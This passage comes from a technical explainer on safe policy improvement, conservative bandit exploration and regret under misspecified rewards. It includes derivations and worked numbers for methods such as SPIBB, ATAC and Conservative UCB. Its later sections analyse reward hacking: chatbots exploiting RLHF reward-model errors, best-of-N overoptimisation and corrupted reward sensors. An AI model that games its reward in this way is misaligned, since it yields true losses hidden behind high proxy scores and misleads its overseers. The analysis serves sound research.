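where e* and e_b are the model's errors averaged over the states that the optimal policy and the baseline visit. Suppose γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and the baseline's regret is 2. The factor in front is then 180. If both average errors are 0.01, the first term is 3.6 and the bound is just the baseline's regret, so the theorem promises only that the policy does no worse. If both errors fall to 0.001, the bound drops to 0.36, which means a gain of at least 1.64.

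For a policy that is optimal in the estimated model, the corresponding bound is 180 times the largest error anywhere. A single action that never appears in the data can have an error of 2, which makes the bound 360, even though no two policies here can differ by more than 20.

Finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Even finding the worst world for a given policy is NP-hard, because that world must be both bad for the new policy and good for the baseline. If the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly, its return is the same in every plausible world, and the problem becomes an ordinary worst-case problem that computers can solve efficiently.

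Petrik and colleagues build an approximate algorithm on that assumption, which they argue is reasonable because the baseline usually generated the data. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline sometimes takes every action, the assumption requires it to be free of error everywhere, which brings back the naive method. They add that the algorithm needs a separate safety test to keep its guarantee, and that this test consistently failed in their experiments.

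### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues propose a simpler rule, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB). It counts how often each action appears in the records for each state. If the count is below a threshold N∧, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

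Say the threshold is 10, and in some state the baseline goes up 50% of the time, left 30%, right 15% and down 5%. The records contain 50, 30, 15 and 2 examples of these moves. Down looks best, but that estimate is based on only two examples, so its probability stays at 5%. If left looks best among the other three, it gets the remaining 95%. The naive method would always go down.

With |X| states, |A| actions and total returns between −V_max and V_max, the published theorem gives the margin as

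ζ = 4εV_max/(1 − γ) − (estimated gain), where ε = √( (2/N∧) ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ) ).

Here ε limits how wrong the estimated chances of the next state can be for any action that passes the threshold. An error of that size can misjudge the future by an amount proportional to εV_max at each step, and the discount factor makes about 1/(1 − γ) steps count. The factor 2^|X| is there because the estimate has to be accurate for every possible group of next states. The last term is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model, which nobody knows until the algorithm has run. Setting it to zero and solving for the threshold gives

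N∧ = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ).

In a small problem with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, V_max = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6. The method therefore needs about 8.2 million recorded examples of an action in a given state before it may change how often the policy takes that action there. Covering all 100 state-action pairs requires at least 820 million records. With fewer, the certificate still holds, but the new policy is mostly or entirely the same as the old one. Halving ζ quadruples the requirement.

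Nobody runs the method this way. Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 5, 10 and 20. On their grid, where γ was 0.95, a threshold of 20 with δ = 0.05 gives a ζ of about 128, while every return lies between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee at the settings where the method proved useful, and the evidence for the method there is experimental.

That evidence is fairly good. Laroche and colleagues averaged the worst 1% of their 100,000 repetitions. On the grid, SPIBB's average stayed at or above the baseline, except for small lapses with low thresholds and very few records. On random problems with a baseline close to optimal, SPIBB was the only method whose average for the worst 1% didn't fall below the baseline. When the baseline was poor, the naive method did better than SPIBB, because almost any change was an improvement and SPIBB was too slow to make changes.

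A neural-network version for steering a simulated helicopter uses similarity to recorded situations instead of exact counts. With thresholds of 8 or more, it beat the baseline even in its worst 10% of runs. The same network without the rule got the lowest possible score in its worst 10%. A variant that is also allowed to reduce the probability of a poorly recorded action usually performed better still, although the proof doesn't cover it.

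### Getting more from the same records

Much of the later work tries to lower the data requirement. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, remove the factor 2^|X| by rewriting each action as a series of yes-or-no questions. An action that can lead to four states becomes three questions: did it lead to the first state, if not, to the second, and if not, to the third? A yes-or-no probability is much easier to estimate than a whole distribution. The rewriting happens only in the proof, so the algorithm and the records stay as they were. The logarithm becomes ln(8|X|²|A|²/δ), which grows far more slowly with the number of states. With the other values as in the example, the examples needed per state and action are:

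| States | Original bound | Yes-or-no bound |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.2 million | 4.6 million |
| 100 | 25 million | 5.5 million |
| 1,000 | 226 million | 6.9 million |

A second version of their bound, which uses the exact distribution of a yes-or-no estimate, is even tighter. In experiments on the grid, it let the policy start improving with about half as many records. But Wienhöft and colleagues describe the number of records needed for a real certificate as infeasible in practice.

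Engelen and colleagues add outside knowledge. If a robot's wheels are known to slip with the same probability in every room, for example, records from all the rooms can be pooled into one estimate. Without using any data, their method also discards any action whose best possible result is worse than another action's guaranteed result. On some benchmarks, each step reduced the records needed by a factor of about a hundred. With pooling, however, a wrong estimate affects many states at once, and the worst runs fell further below the baseline than under plain SPIBB. The losses stayed within the certified margin, but this was easy because the margin was wide, at about 2,895 in a simulated taxi task with a threshold of 200.

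*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) softens the threshold by letting the policy change by an amount that depends on how uncertain the local estimates are, and it reports significantly better results than earlier methods. According to Wienhöft and colleagues, this method's guarantee depends on an assumption that rarely holds. Another extension, *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019), covers the case where the baseline has to be inferred from the data.

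### Pessimism about the difference in large problems

Counting visits works only if states recur. A robot that reads its joint angles to several decimals may never be in the same state twice, so it needs a function, typically a neural network, to estimate values for states it has not seen. Those estimates can be badly wrong for actions that the records hardly cover, and the errors spread as the system builds one estimate on another. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (September 2026) describes the common remedy, which is to keep the policy close to actions in the data or lower the estimated values of actions outside it.

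Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of this with a guarantee. Their algorithm, ATAC, is a game between two networks. The *actor* proposes a policy π. The *critic* then looks for a value function f that makes π look as bad as possible compared with the baseline, and pays a penalty for contradicting the recorded rewards and transitions. A setting β ≥ 0 controls the size of the penalty. The actor's score is

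L(π, f) = average over recorded states of [f's value for π's action − f's value for the baseline's action].

The proof takes two steps. First, the true value function of the actor's policy π is one of the critic's options, and it incurs no penalty because it fits the data perfectly. The critic picks a function that gives the actor a score no higher than this one would, so the actor's score can't exceed its true gain over the baseline (scaled by 1 − γ). Second, an actor that copies the baseline scores zero whatever the critic picks. The highest-scoring actor therefore scores at least zero, so its true gain is also at least zero.

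This holds for every β. At β = 0 the algorithm ignores the rewards and imitates the baseline. Earlier methods were pessimistic about the new policy's return instead of the difference between its return and the baseline's, as in the choice of a₂ over the coin flip. They are sure to improve on the baseline only if β is well chosen, which is a drawback offline, where there is no safe way to try out settings.

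For a fixed β, the amount by which ATAC may fall short of the baseline shrinks like 1/√N as the number of records N grows, apart from the error in solving the game. The bound on its regret against the best policy that the data cover shrinks more slowly, like 1/N^(1/3). Some of the critic's errors cancel when ATAC is compared with the baseline. The theorem does not specify its constants, so it can't be used to calculate a number of records to compare with SPIBB's 8.2 million.

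Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on D4RL, a collection of recorded control tasks. On one set of walking-robot data, the policy that produced the records scored 14.8 and ATAC scored 92.5. In a hopping task, ATAC beat the baseline with values of β from 0.01 to 10. But on eight sets of data recorded from people controlling a robot hand, or from policies imitating them, ATAC did worse than the recorded behaviour. In one task the score fell from 86.1 to 0.1. None of the other offline algorithms compared beat the recorded behaviour there.

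The theorem assumes that the actor can copy the baseline exactly and that the critic can represent the true value function. The first assumption probably fails on the human data, because a person's next move may depend on things missing from the recorded state. For large problems, such a certificate depends on hard-to-check assumptions about the networks.

### Bad luck in the records and bad luck in a run

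All these certificates concern *expected* return. Suppose the baseline earns 60 every time, and a new policy earns 100 in 90% of runs and loses 290 in the other 10%. The new policy's expected return is 61, so it counts as an improvement. δ is the chance that the records were misleading about that expectation. More records make δ smaller, but they don't change how often the new policy loses 290.

When Laroche and colleagues report the worst 1% of runs, each run is a complete repetition of the experiment with a new set of records, scored by the expected return of the resulting policy. Their figure therefore shows how poor a policy the method can produce from unlucky data, but not how badly a single episode can go under a policy the method has approved.

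*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds a limit on the risk of each action within a run. The user must know which states are unsafe and list them, along with the goal states. From the records, the algorithm computes a pessimistic estimate of the chance that each action leads to an unsafe state before a goal state, assuming that the safest available actions follow. It then removes every action whose estimated chance exceeds a chosen limit, and applies SPIBB to the rest. In a Pacman-like maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of repetitions with this shield did better than the average repetition without it. However, a policy that repeatedly takes permitted risks can exceed the limit over a whole run, because the estimate assumes safe actions afterwards and doesn't count risks already taken.

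The certificates also take the reward as given. Petrik and colleagues explicitly assume that "the true reward r of the MDP is known". They add that the method extends easily to estimated rewards, which is right if the estimates are merely noisy. Laroche and colleagues estimate the average reward from the records, and Thomas and colleagues reweight the recorded returns. If the records contained only average speed, any of these methods could certify the traffic policy described earlier, which lengthened commutes.

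## Can one algorithm give both guarantees, and at what price?

A company that experiments on live customers wants a single learner to end up near the best option without falling far behind the company's current option along the way. Suppose the reward is correct, so the only difficulty is meeting both guarantees at once.

A learner's *regret to option i* is how much less reward it collects over n rounds than it would by playing option i every time. Regret to the best option is the cumulative regret discussed earlier, and regret to the baseline is the negative of the learner's improvement over the baseline. The best option's reward is at least the baseline's, so regret to the baseline can't exceed regret to the best option. A learner whose regret to the best option grows like √n therefore already has a baseline guarantee, with a margin that also grows like √n. Shrinking that margin can add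 very little or a great deal to the regret to the best option, depending on what the learner observes.

### When the learner sees what every option paid

In the *full information* setting, the learner divides its weight among the options in each round, earns the weighted average of their payoffs, and then sees every option's payoff. For example, an investor who spreads money over several funds can look up each evening what every fund earned, including those she left out.

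Standard algorithms shift weight towards whatever has done well. Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008) show in *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* that this can do worse than an even split. Suppose one fund pays 1 on odd days and 0 on even days, and another does the reverse. Over 10,000 days each fund earns 5,000, and so does any fixed split between them. After the first fund pays, a typical algorithm moves about 1/√n of its weight to that fund, where n is the number of days, so it moves about 0.01 here. The second fund pays the next day, so the algorithm earns about 0.01 less than an even split, and then it moves the weight back. This happens every second day, so the algorithm loses about 50 in total.

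Even-Dar and colleagues prove a tradeoff for any algorithm that sets the weights on two options using only the difference in their total earnings. Over n rounds, its regret to the best option multiplied by its regret to the average is at least of order n, so halving one can double the other.

Their method, Phased Aggression, avoids this limit. It takes any learning algorithm whose regret to the best is at most R and starts it at a weight of only 1/R, with the rest on the baseline. Each time the best option gets 2R ahead of the baseline, the method restarts the learning algorithm and doubles its weight. A phase with weight w can lose at most wR to the baseline, because the learning algorithm is never more than R behind. A phase that ends in a doubling gains at least wR, because the best option was 2R ahead and the learning algorithm was within R of it. Before a phase that could lose 8, for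 example, the method has gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The same pattern holds for every phase, so its regret to the baseline is never more than 1.

The bound on regret to the best rises from R to 2R(log₂ R + 1). With five options and 10,000 rounds, a standard algorithm has R of about 90, so the new bound is about 1,340. Sani, Neu and Lazaric (2014) reduce this increase in *Exploiting easy data in online optimization*, and also allow the baseline to be an algorithm that learns. Their method fixes the baseline's weight at 1 − η, where η is small, and starts the other algorithm's weight at η. After each round it multiplies the other algorithm's weight by 1 + ηd, where d is how much more that algorithm earned than the baseline in that round.

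A short proof shows that this protects the baseline. If the learning algorithm holds a share s of the total weight and its gain over the baseline in a round is d, the method's gain over the baseline is sd, and the total weight grows by a factor of 1 + ηsd. The total starts at 1 and can't fall below 1 − η, because the baseline's weight stays at 1 − η. Since ln(1 + x) ≤ x, the gains sd must add up to at least ln(1 − η)/η. For η up to a half, the method therefore loses at most 2 ln 2, or about 1.4, relative to the baseline, however long it runs. The extra regret against the best is at most about 607 over 10,000 rounds when losses lie between 0 and 1.

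For two options, Koolen (2013), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier*, works out exactly which pairs of guarantees are possible. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that treats the options equally can hold its regret to each at about 40. If it favours one, it can cut its regret to that option to 0.85, but its regret to the other rises to 201. Guaranteeing exactly zero regret to one option raises the regret to the other to 10,000, because the learner can never put any weight on the second option. Kapralov and Panigrahy (2010), in *Prediction strategies without loss*, find the best possible trade-off for any number of options, up to constants. With K options, a learner can hold its loss to the baseline to Z√n, for a small Z of its choice, if it accepts regret to the best option of order √(n log(K/Z)). Because Z appears inside a logarithm, making it much smaller raises the regret to the best option only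 slightly.

### When it sees only the option it chose

A bandit player who stays with the baseline learns nothing about the other machines. To find out whether one of them is better, the player has to pull it, and if it is worse, the player loses reward relative to the baseline.

Lattimore measures the resulting trade-off. Let Bᵢ be a learner's worst-case regret to arm i, meaning the largest it can be for any set of average payoffs. With K arms and n rounds, every learner must satisfy

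Bᵢ ≥ Σ n/Bⱼ, summed over all the other arms j,

up to constant factors and with the right-hand side capped at n. Conversely, for any list of numbers that satisfies these inequalities, some learner achieves it up to a constant. The lists in which no number can fall without another rising form the *Pareto regret frontier*.

With five arms and 10,000 rounds, equal treatment gives √(n(K − 1)) = 200 for each arm. If regret to the baseline is limited to 10, the four terms n/Bⱼ can add up to at most 10, so at least one of the other arms has a Bⱼ of 4,000 or more. If the limit is 4, that figure rises to 10,000, which equals the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing.

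The proof compares possible worlds, as the proof of the Lai–Robbins bound does. In the first world, the baseline has a mean reward of 0.5 and every other arm k has a mean reward of 0.5 − εₖ. World k is the same except that arm k has a mean reward of 0.5 + εₖ, which makes it the best arm. The proof sets εₖ = 4Bₖ/n.

1. In world k, each pull of any other arm costs at least εₖ. To keep its regret to arm k within Bₖ, the learner can make at most n/4 such pulls, so it must play arm k at least three quarters of the time.
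2. In the first world, by the same reasoning, it must play the baseline at least three quarters of the time.
3. The two worlds differ only in what arm k pays. To behave so differently in them, the learner has to pull arm k on the order of 1/εₖ² times even in the first world.
4. Each of those pulls costs εₖ relative to the baseline. Arm k therefore adds about 1/εₖ to the regret to the baseline, which is proportional to n/Bₖ. Adding up the arms gives the inequality.

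The constants in this argument are loose. In the example they reduce the proven minimum from 4,000 to a few hundred, which is still well above Koolen's 201 for the easier problem.

With two arms, the frontier requires B₁ times B₂ to be at least of order n. Even-Dar and colleagues found the same limit for standard algorithms under full information, where a better algorithm could avoid it. No algorithm can avoid it in a bandit, because the limit comes from missing data.

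Lattimore calls the result "elegant, but disappointing", and his simulations support this view. With ten arms, a learner that favoured the first arm did better than one that favoured none when the best arm was the first or second, and worse when it was any of the other eight.

The result changes if the baseline chooses at random and sometimes tries every option. For example, a website that already shows visitors a random selection of pages collects data on all of them while following its baseline. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies learners that choose a combination of parts, such as a route made up of road segments, and observe the loss from each part they use. If the baseline uses every part with at least some minimum probability, one algorithm can keep its regret against the baseline at order log n and its regret against the best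 combination at about √n, even against an adversary. The baseline doesn't have to use the best route, as long as each of that route's segments is on some route the baseline uses.

Their method repeatedly doubles the learner's weight, as Phased Aggression does, and restarts more cautiously when the learner's regret exceeds its budget. They show that without this coverage, keeping regret against the baseline logarithmic can force regret against the optimum of order n/log n, which is nearly linear. A company with a single fixed default has no such coverage, so Lattimore's frontier applies to it.

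### Exploring on a budget

Few companies would insist on losing no more than 10 units ever, but many would accept losing a few per cent. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study a learner with a default arm that pays μ₀ on average and K alternatives. At every round t, the total expected reward of the arms played so far must be at least

(1 − α) μ₀ t.

The difference between the learner's total and this requirement is its *budget*. Suppose α = 0.1, μ₀ = 0.5, and mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. The requirement then rises by 0.45 each round. Pulling the default earns 0.5 on average and adds 0.05 to the budget, while pulling an arm that always gives zero reward subtracts 0.45. Nine default pulls therefore offset one pull of the zero-reward arm.

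The learner doesn't know the true averages, so Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, uses confidence intervals in two opposite ways. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes an upper and a lower confidence limit for every arm's average.
2. It picks the arm with the highest upper limit, as an ordinary upper-confidence-bound algorithm would.
3. It works out the lowest plausible budget after playing that arm. For this it values all its past pulls, and the proposed one, at their lower limits.
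4. If the result is zero or more, it plays the arm. Otherwise it plays the default.

In the example, the learner plays the default for the first nine rounds. By the tenth, it has already earned the 4.5 it needs, so it can try an arm that might give no reward. One noisy reward is weak evidence about the arm, so the arm's lower limit probably stays near zero and the learner returns to the default for another run of rounds. The lower limits of the good arms rise as evidence builds up. Once an arm's lower limit passes 0.45, playing it adds to the estimated budget, so the learner no longer needs to build up the budget with the default first.

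With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB meets the requirement in every round and has a regret of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the usual cost of learning, and the second is the price of the constraint. Exploring any one arm can lower the estimated budget by at most about 12L/Δ₀, where Δ₀ is how far the default falls short of the best arm. Each default pull restores αμ₀, so refilling the budget takes about 12L/(Δ₀αμ₀) pulls. Each of these costs Δ₀ in regret, which cancels the Δ₀ in the number of pulls and leaves a cost proportional to L/(αμ₀) for each arm.

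With four alternatives and 10,000 rounds, the two terms are 200 and 80 if we ignore constants and logarithms. But with the tighter of Wu and colleagues' confidence intervals and δ = 1/n, the logarithmic factor L is about 18, and the terms become 850 and 1,450. A simpler plan would be to play the default until the budget could cover the worst-case regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm, and then start learning. Even if that regret were only 200, the plan would play the default for 200/0.05 = 4,000 rounds before trying an alternative.

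Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Any learner that meets the requirement has, on some problem, expected regret of at least the larger of about K/(51αμ₀) and √(Kn)/7.2. This matches the upper bound apart from constants and the factor L. In the example the two terms are 1.6 and 28, so the larger one comes from learning. The constraint's term is larger only if α is below about 0.6%. The bound holds even if the learner has to meet the requirement only in the last round.

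### Why a percentage costs less than a fixed limit

According to Lattimore, protecting the baseline greatly increases regret to the other arms, while Wu and colleagues find that it adds fairly little. Both are right, because Wu and colleagues allow the learner to lose 10% of the baseline's reward, and this allowance grows with the number of rounds. In the example, the learner may be 5 units behind the baseline after 100 rounds and 500 behind after 10,000. If we put 500 into Lattimore's frontier as the regret to the baseline, the minimum regret to the other arms is 40,000/500 = 80, which is less than the 200 that bandit learning incurs anyway. In general, an allowance of αμ₀n gives a minimum of nK/(αμ₀n) = K/(αμ₀), which is the second term in the bound for Conservative UCB without its logarithm.

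| Permitted loss α | Shortfall allowed after 10,000 rounds | Regret forced by the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 80 |
| 4% | 200 | 200 |
| 1% | 50 | 800 |
| 0.2% | 10 | 4,000 |
| 0.08% | 4 | 10,000 |

Because the table leaves out constants, the regret from the constraint overtakes the ordinary regret of 200 at 4%, rather than at 0.6% as in the proven bound. At 0.2%, the regret from the constraint is 4,000, as before.

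The timing of the losses matters too. Lattimore's algorithm limits only the total loss at the end, so it can experiment from the first round. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, it had lower regret than Conservative UCB but broke the 10% rule early on. A company with plenty of cash might reasonably prefer it, but one that has to pay salaries every month might run out of money before it benefits.

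A percentage constraint also needs a reward scale with a meaningful zero. Adding 100 to every payoff leaves the differences between arms unchanged but raises 10% of the default's reward from 0.05 to 10.05 a round. The learner could then play the worst arm forever without violating the constraint. The constraint therefore suits revenue, where zero means no sales, much better than a satisfaction score with an arbitrary scale.

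### Linear bandits and stricter constraints

Wu and colleagues' requirement applies to expected reward and can fail with probability δ. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) applies it instead to the reward actually received, and guarantees it with certainty. The learner tries an arm other than the default only if its total reward would still meet the requirement after a pull that returned nothing. If the experiment in the tenth round returns 1, the learner can try again at once, whereas Conservative UCB would still value that pull at close to zero. The regret from playing the default then stays below a constant, however long the learner runs. The method requires the default's reward to be known, or at least to lie within a known range.

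The same approach works for *linear bandits*, where an arm's average payoff is a weighted sum of d known features and the learner must learn the weights. Trying one arm therefore also gives information about others. In the regret bound that Du and colleagues prove for their method, the constraint adds a term of about d²/α, up to logarithms, which depends on the number of features rather than the number of arms. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) covers the contextual version, where the available arms and the baseline's choice can change from round to round.

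*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) forbid saving up altogether by requiring the expected reward in every round to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. This would rule out the first pull of any unknown arm in an ordinary bandit, but in a linear problem, a slight variation on the baseline's action has almost the same expected reward and still gives some information about the weights.

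If the baseline's payoff is uncertain, a poorly designed test can count the same error twice, once against the new arm and once in favour of the baseline. Cheng (2026) avoids this in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* by bounding the difference between the two payoffs directly, much as Petrik and colleagues do for offline policies. In Cheng's experiments, the learner had to fall back on the baseline far less often.

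### Conservative exploration in reinforcement learning

In a decision process, going back to the baseline may not start refilling the budget immediately. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that an experiment can leave the learner in a state very different from the one the baseline would have reached. A delivery robot that tries a new route and ends up across town earns nothing while it drives back, even if it follows its old policy from then on. The paper concludes that a learner that explores therefore can't be guaranteed never to fall behind the baseline, only never to fall far behind it.

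That weaker guarantee again adds only modest regret. CUCRL2, a conservative version of UCRL2, achieves regret of order √n, according to *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023). The paper itself studies a stricter rule, which each episode must satisfy without counting surplus reward from earlier episodes, and its algorithm still achieves near-optimal regret.

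A learner can explore under such a rule by randomising. If the baseline earns 0.5 an episode and α is 0.1, the learner could follow the baseline with probability 0.9 and an untested policy otherwise. Even if the untested policy earned nothing, the expected return would be 0.45, the minimum the rule allows. However, one episode in ten might earn nothing, because the rule limits only the average.

These methods estimate a model of the process state by state, which isn't practical for large problems. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) uses no model. It estimates from past episodes what a new policy would earn, as offline methods do, and deploys the policy only if it satisfies the constraint. This works only if the baseline explores enough for its records to give information about other policies.

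## What does a regret bound certify when the reward is wrong?

Researchers use "misspecification" for two different problems. Suppose a news website wants to show the headline that its readers will find most worthwhile. If it collects honest ratings from readers but predicts them with a model that is too simple, such as a straight line where the true relationship is a curve, the learner's *model* is misspecified. If it records clicks instead, the feedback measures the wrong thing, and the reward is misspecified in the sense defined earlier.

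A wrong reward does more damage. Suppose 60% of visitors click on headline A and 50% on headline B, but a visit is worth an average of 0.2 to a reader who sees A and 0.5 to one who sees B. If clicks are the reward, the earlier bound for a gap of 0.1 applies, and on average UCB1 shows B at most about 11,050 times in a million visits. It shows A at least about 989,000 times and loses 0.3 of true value each time, so its true regret is at least about 297,000. An algorithm with a tighter bound on click regret would show B less often and lose more.

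### If the proxy is nearly right everywhere

A regret bound on the proxy does carry over if the two rewards are close in every state and action:

|R̃(s, a) − R(s, a)| ≤ ε.

A policy's return is an average of rewards under its occupancy measure, so swapping one reward for the other changes no policy's return by more than ε. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward. For any policy π,

J(π*, R) ≤ J(π*, R̃) + ε,

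J(π, R) ≥ J(π, R̃) − ε.

Subtract the second line from the first. The left side is the true regret of π, and the right side is J(π*, R̃) − J(π, R̃) + 2ε. Since π* earns at most as much proxy reward as the best policy for the proxy,

**true regret(π) ≤ proxy regret(π) + 2ε.**

If the proxy reward is always within ε = 0.02 of the true reward and a policy's proxy regret is 0.01 per step, its true regret is at most 0.01 + 2ε = 0.05 per step. More data can reduce the proxy regret to zero, but the 2ε term remains and allows a loss of 40,000 over a million steps. The factor of 2 is necessary. If two actions are truly worth 0.52 and 0.48 and the proxy reward is 0.5 for both, an optimiser can choose the worse one with zero proxy regret and lose 0.04.

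The bound can also be far too loose. Doubling every reward makes ε large but doesn't change which policy is best. *STARC* (2023) therefore defines distances between reward functions that are zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies the same way. It proves that these distances bound worst-case regret from above and below, so worst-case regret is low if and only if the distance is small.

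Real proxies often fail the condition. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming a uniform ε but noted that all of their own examples violate it. In the boat race, the loop in the lagoon has a high observed reward and a true reward of zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is then close to 1, so the bound allows a regret of about 2, although no policy can have a regret above 1.

### Why a small average error is not enough

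Designers can more easily measure a proxy's average error on data they already have. To train a chatbot, for example, designers collect people's comparisons of pairs of answers, fit a reward model that predicts these comparisons well on average, and train the chatbot to score highly on that model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) warn in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chatbot may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

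Suppose one state makes up 1 in 10,000 data points, and the proxy overrates it by 1 but is right about everything else. The average error is only 0.0001. But if the error makes this state look like the best one, an optimiser may spend all its time there, where the proxy is off by 1 at every step. True regret can then exceed proxy regret by far more than 0.0002, the most the transfer bound would allow if it worked for averages.

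*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested proxies with a similarly narrow error. They matched the true reward except for a bonus on three transitions. The best policies for three such proxies ranked at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. The experimenters chose the transitions and the size of the bonus to produce this result, so it shows that a few errors can be enough to make a proxy's best policy perform poorly, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur by accident.

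How much an average error can grow depends on *coverage*. For a policy π, let C(π) be the average, over the situations π produces, of how many times more often π produces them than the data do. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

average error under π ≤ √( C(π) × mean squared error in the data ).

A policy that always stays in the overrated state has C = 10,000. The mean squared error is 0.0001, so the limit is 1, which is exactly the error the policy encounters. For a policy that makes everything at most twice as common as it is in the data, C is at most 2 and the limit is about 0.014.

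Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no cleverer algorithm can avoid this dependence. They study a language model that supplies candidate answers and a reward model with a given mean squared error on those answers. For any algorithm and any coverage C of at least 16 that the language model allows, some pair of true reward and reward model fits this description and yet leaves a regret of at least

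¼ √( C × mean squared error ).

With the numbers above, this is 0.25, however much computing the algorithm uses.

Extra computation can even make the answers worse. Best-of-N, a popular method, draws N answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose the highest-scoring answer is a bad one that the language model gives once in 10,000 tries. Best-of-N then returns it about 0.1% of the time when N is 10, 63% when N is 10,000, and more than 99% when N is 50,000. Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-N can grow in proportion to √N. When they ran it on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased.

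There are matching guarantees in the other direction. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, bound the regret of a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward by

2 √(C − 1) × root-mean-square error,

where C now has to cover every action that some candidate estimate would rank first. With ten equally common actions and an error of 0.01, the regret is at most 0.06. If one of those actions has a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 2, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. A pessimistic variant subtracts a penalty for poor coverage, and then only the best policy's coverage matters. To set the penalty, however, the designer has to know how large the error is. If the reward is wrong, that means knowing how wrong it is, which data scored by the same proxy can't reveal.

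A theorem in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret of policies trained with a KL penalty that keeps them near a starting policy. The bound is proportional to the strength of the optimisation, the largest coverage ratio, and the variance of the proxy's error. Because the bound uses the variance, a proxy that overrates everything equally does no harm. Designers can choose where to measure the error, provided they sample the places that optimisation might lead to.

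### When any state's reward may be false

Everitt and colleagues also ask what an agent can achieve if it doesn't assume its observed reward is correct. In their *corrupt-reward decision process*, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function maps this to the reward the agent observes. The agent never observes the true reward, but its regret is measured only in true reward.

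Their No Free Lunch theorem assumes that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst policy there is. The proof pairs each world with its mirror image:

1. Take any world with true reward R. In the mirror world the true reward is 1 − R, and the corruption is such that every state's observed reward is the same as before.
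2. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it collects a true reward of G over t steps in the first world, it collects t − G in the mirror world.
3. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the first world. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror world is then t − m.
4. The agent's regret is M − G in the first world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

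M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the first world, and choosing the world where this regret is largest completes the proof.

In one of their examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. Suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between showering and baking cakes. In one world, each step of showering is truly worth 1 and each step of baking 0. In the other, the values are swapped. A robot that showers for 70 steps has a regret of 30 in the first world and 70 in the second. An even split has a regret of 50 in both, and no policy has a better worst case. Experience doesn't help, because the robot observes the same things in both worlds.

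Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because if the corruption can be arbitrary, the observed reward carries no information about the true one. So they add assumptions that should make the problem much easier. They assume that at most q states are corrupt, and that the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them. They also assume that at least half of the *risky* states (those that might be corrupt) have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and that similar bounds hold for other reward levels.

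Even so, their Theorem 16 gives a long-run regret per step of

1 − 1/|S_risky|,

where |S_risky| is the number of risky states. This holds for an agent that maximises observed reward, and also for a Bayesian agent that knows rewards may be corrupt. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each possible world, updates these as it observes rewards, and maximises the *true* reward that it expects.

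Suppose ten risky states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of them are corrupt. The agent can move to any state in one step. Once it has visited them all, it settles in the state with the highest expected true reward, say the tenth. But it would observe the same rewards in a world where the tenth state is truly worth 0.1 and the first is truly worth 1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, and good states are as common as before. There the agent earns 0.1 per step forever when it could earn 1, so its regret is 0.9 per step. If its prior beliefs instead led it to distrust very high readings and settle in the seventh state, that state would be worth 0.1 in some other possible world.

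The theorem, however, describes the worst case over possible worlds. By definition, the Bayesian agent does as well as possible on average under its own prior, so if the prior is good and gives the bad world a tiny probability, the agent will usually do well. The theorem matters most when nobody has a good basis for choosing a prior about how the reward fails. Everitt and colleagues also show that choosing at random among high-scoring states can reduce the worst-case loss.

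### Checking a reward from somewhere else

The ten-state agent fails because it can learn a state's reward only by being in that state, so if the sensor is faulty there, it has no other reading to check against. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider *decoupled feedback*, where the agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. For example, a supervisor in an office might assess a recording of what the robot did in the shower.

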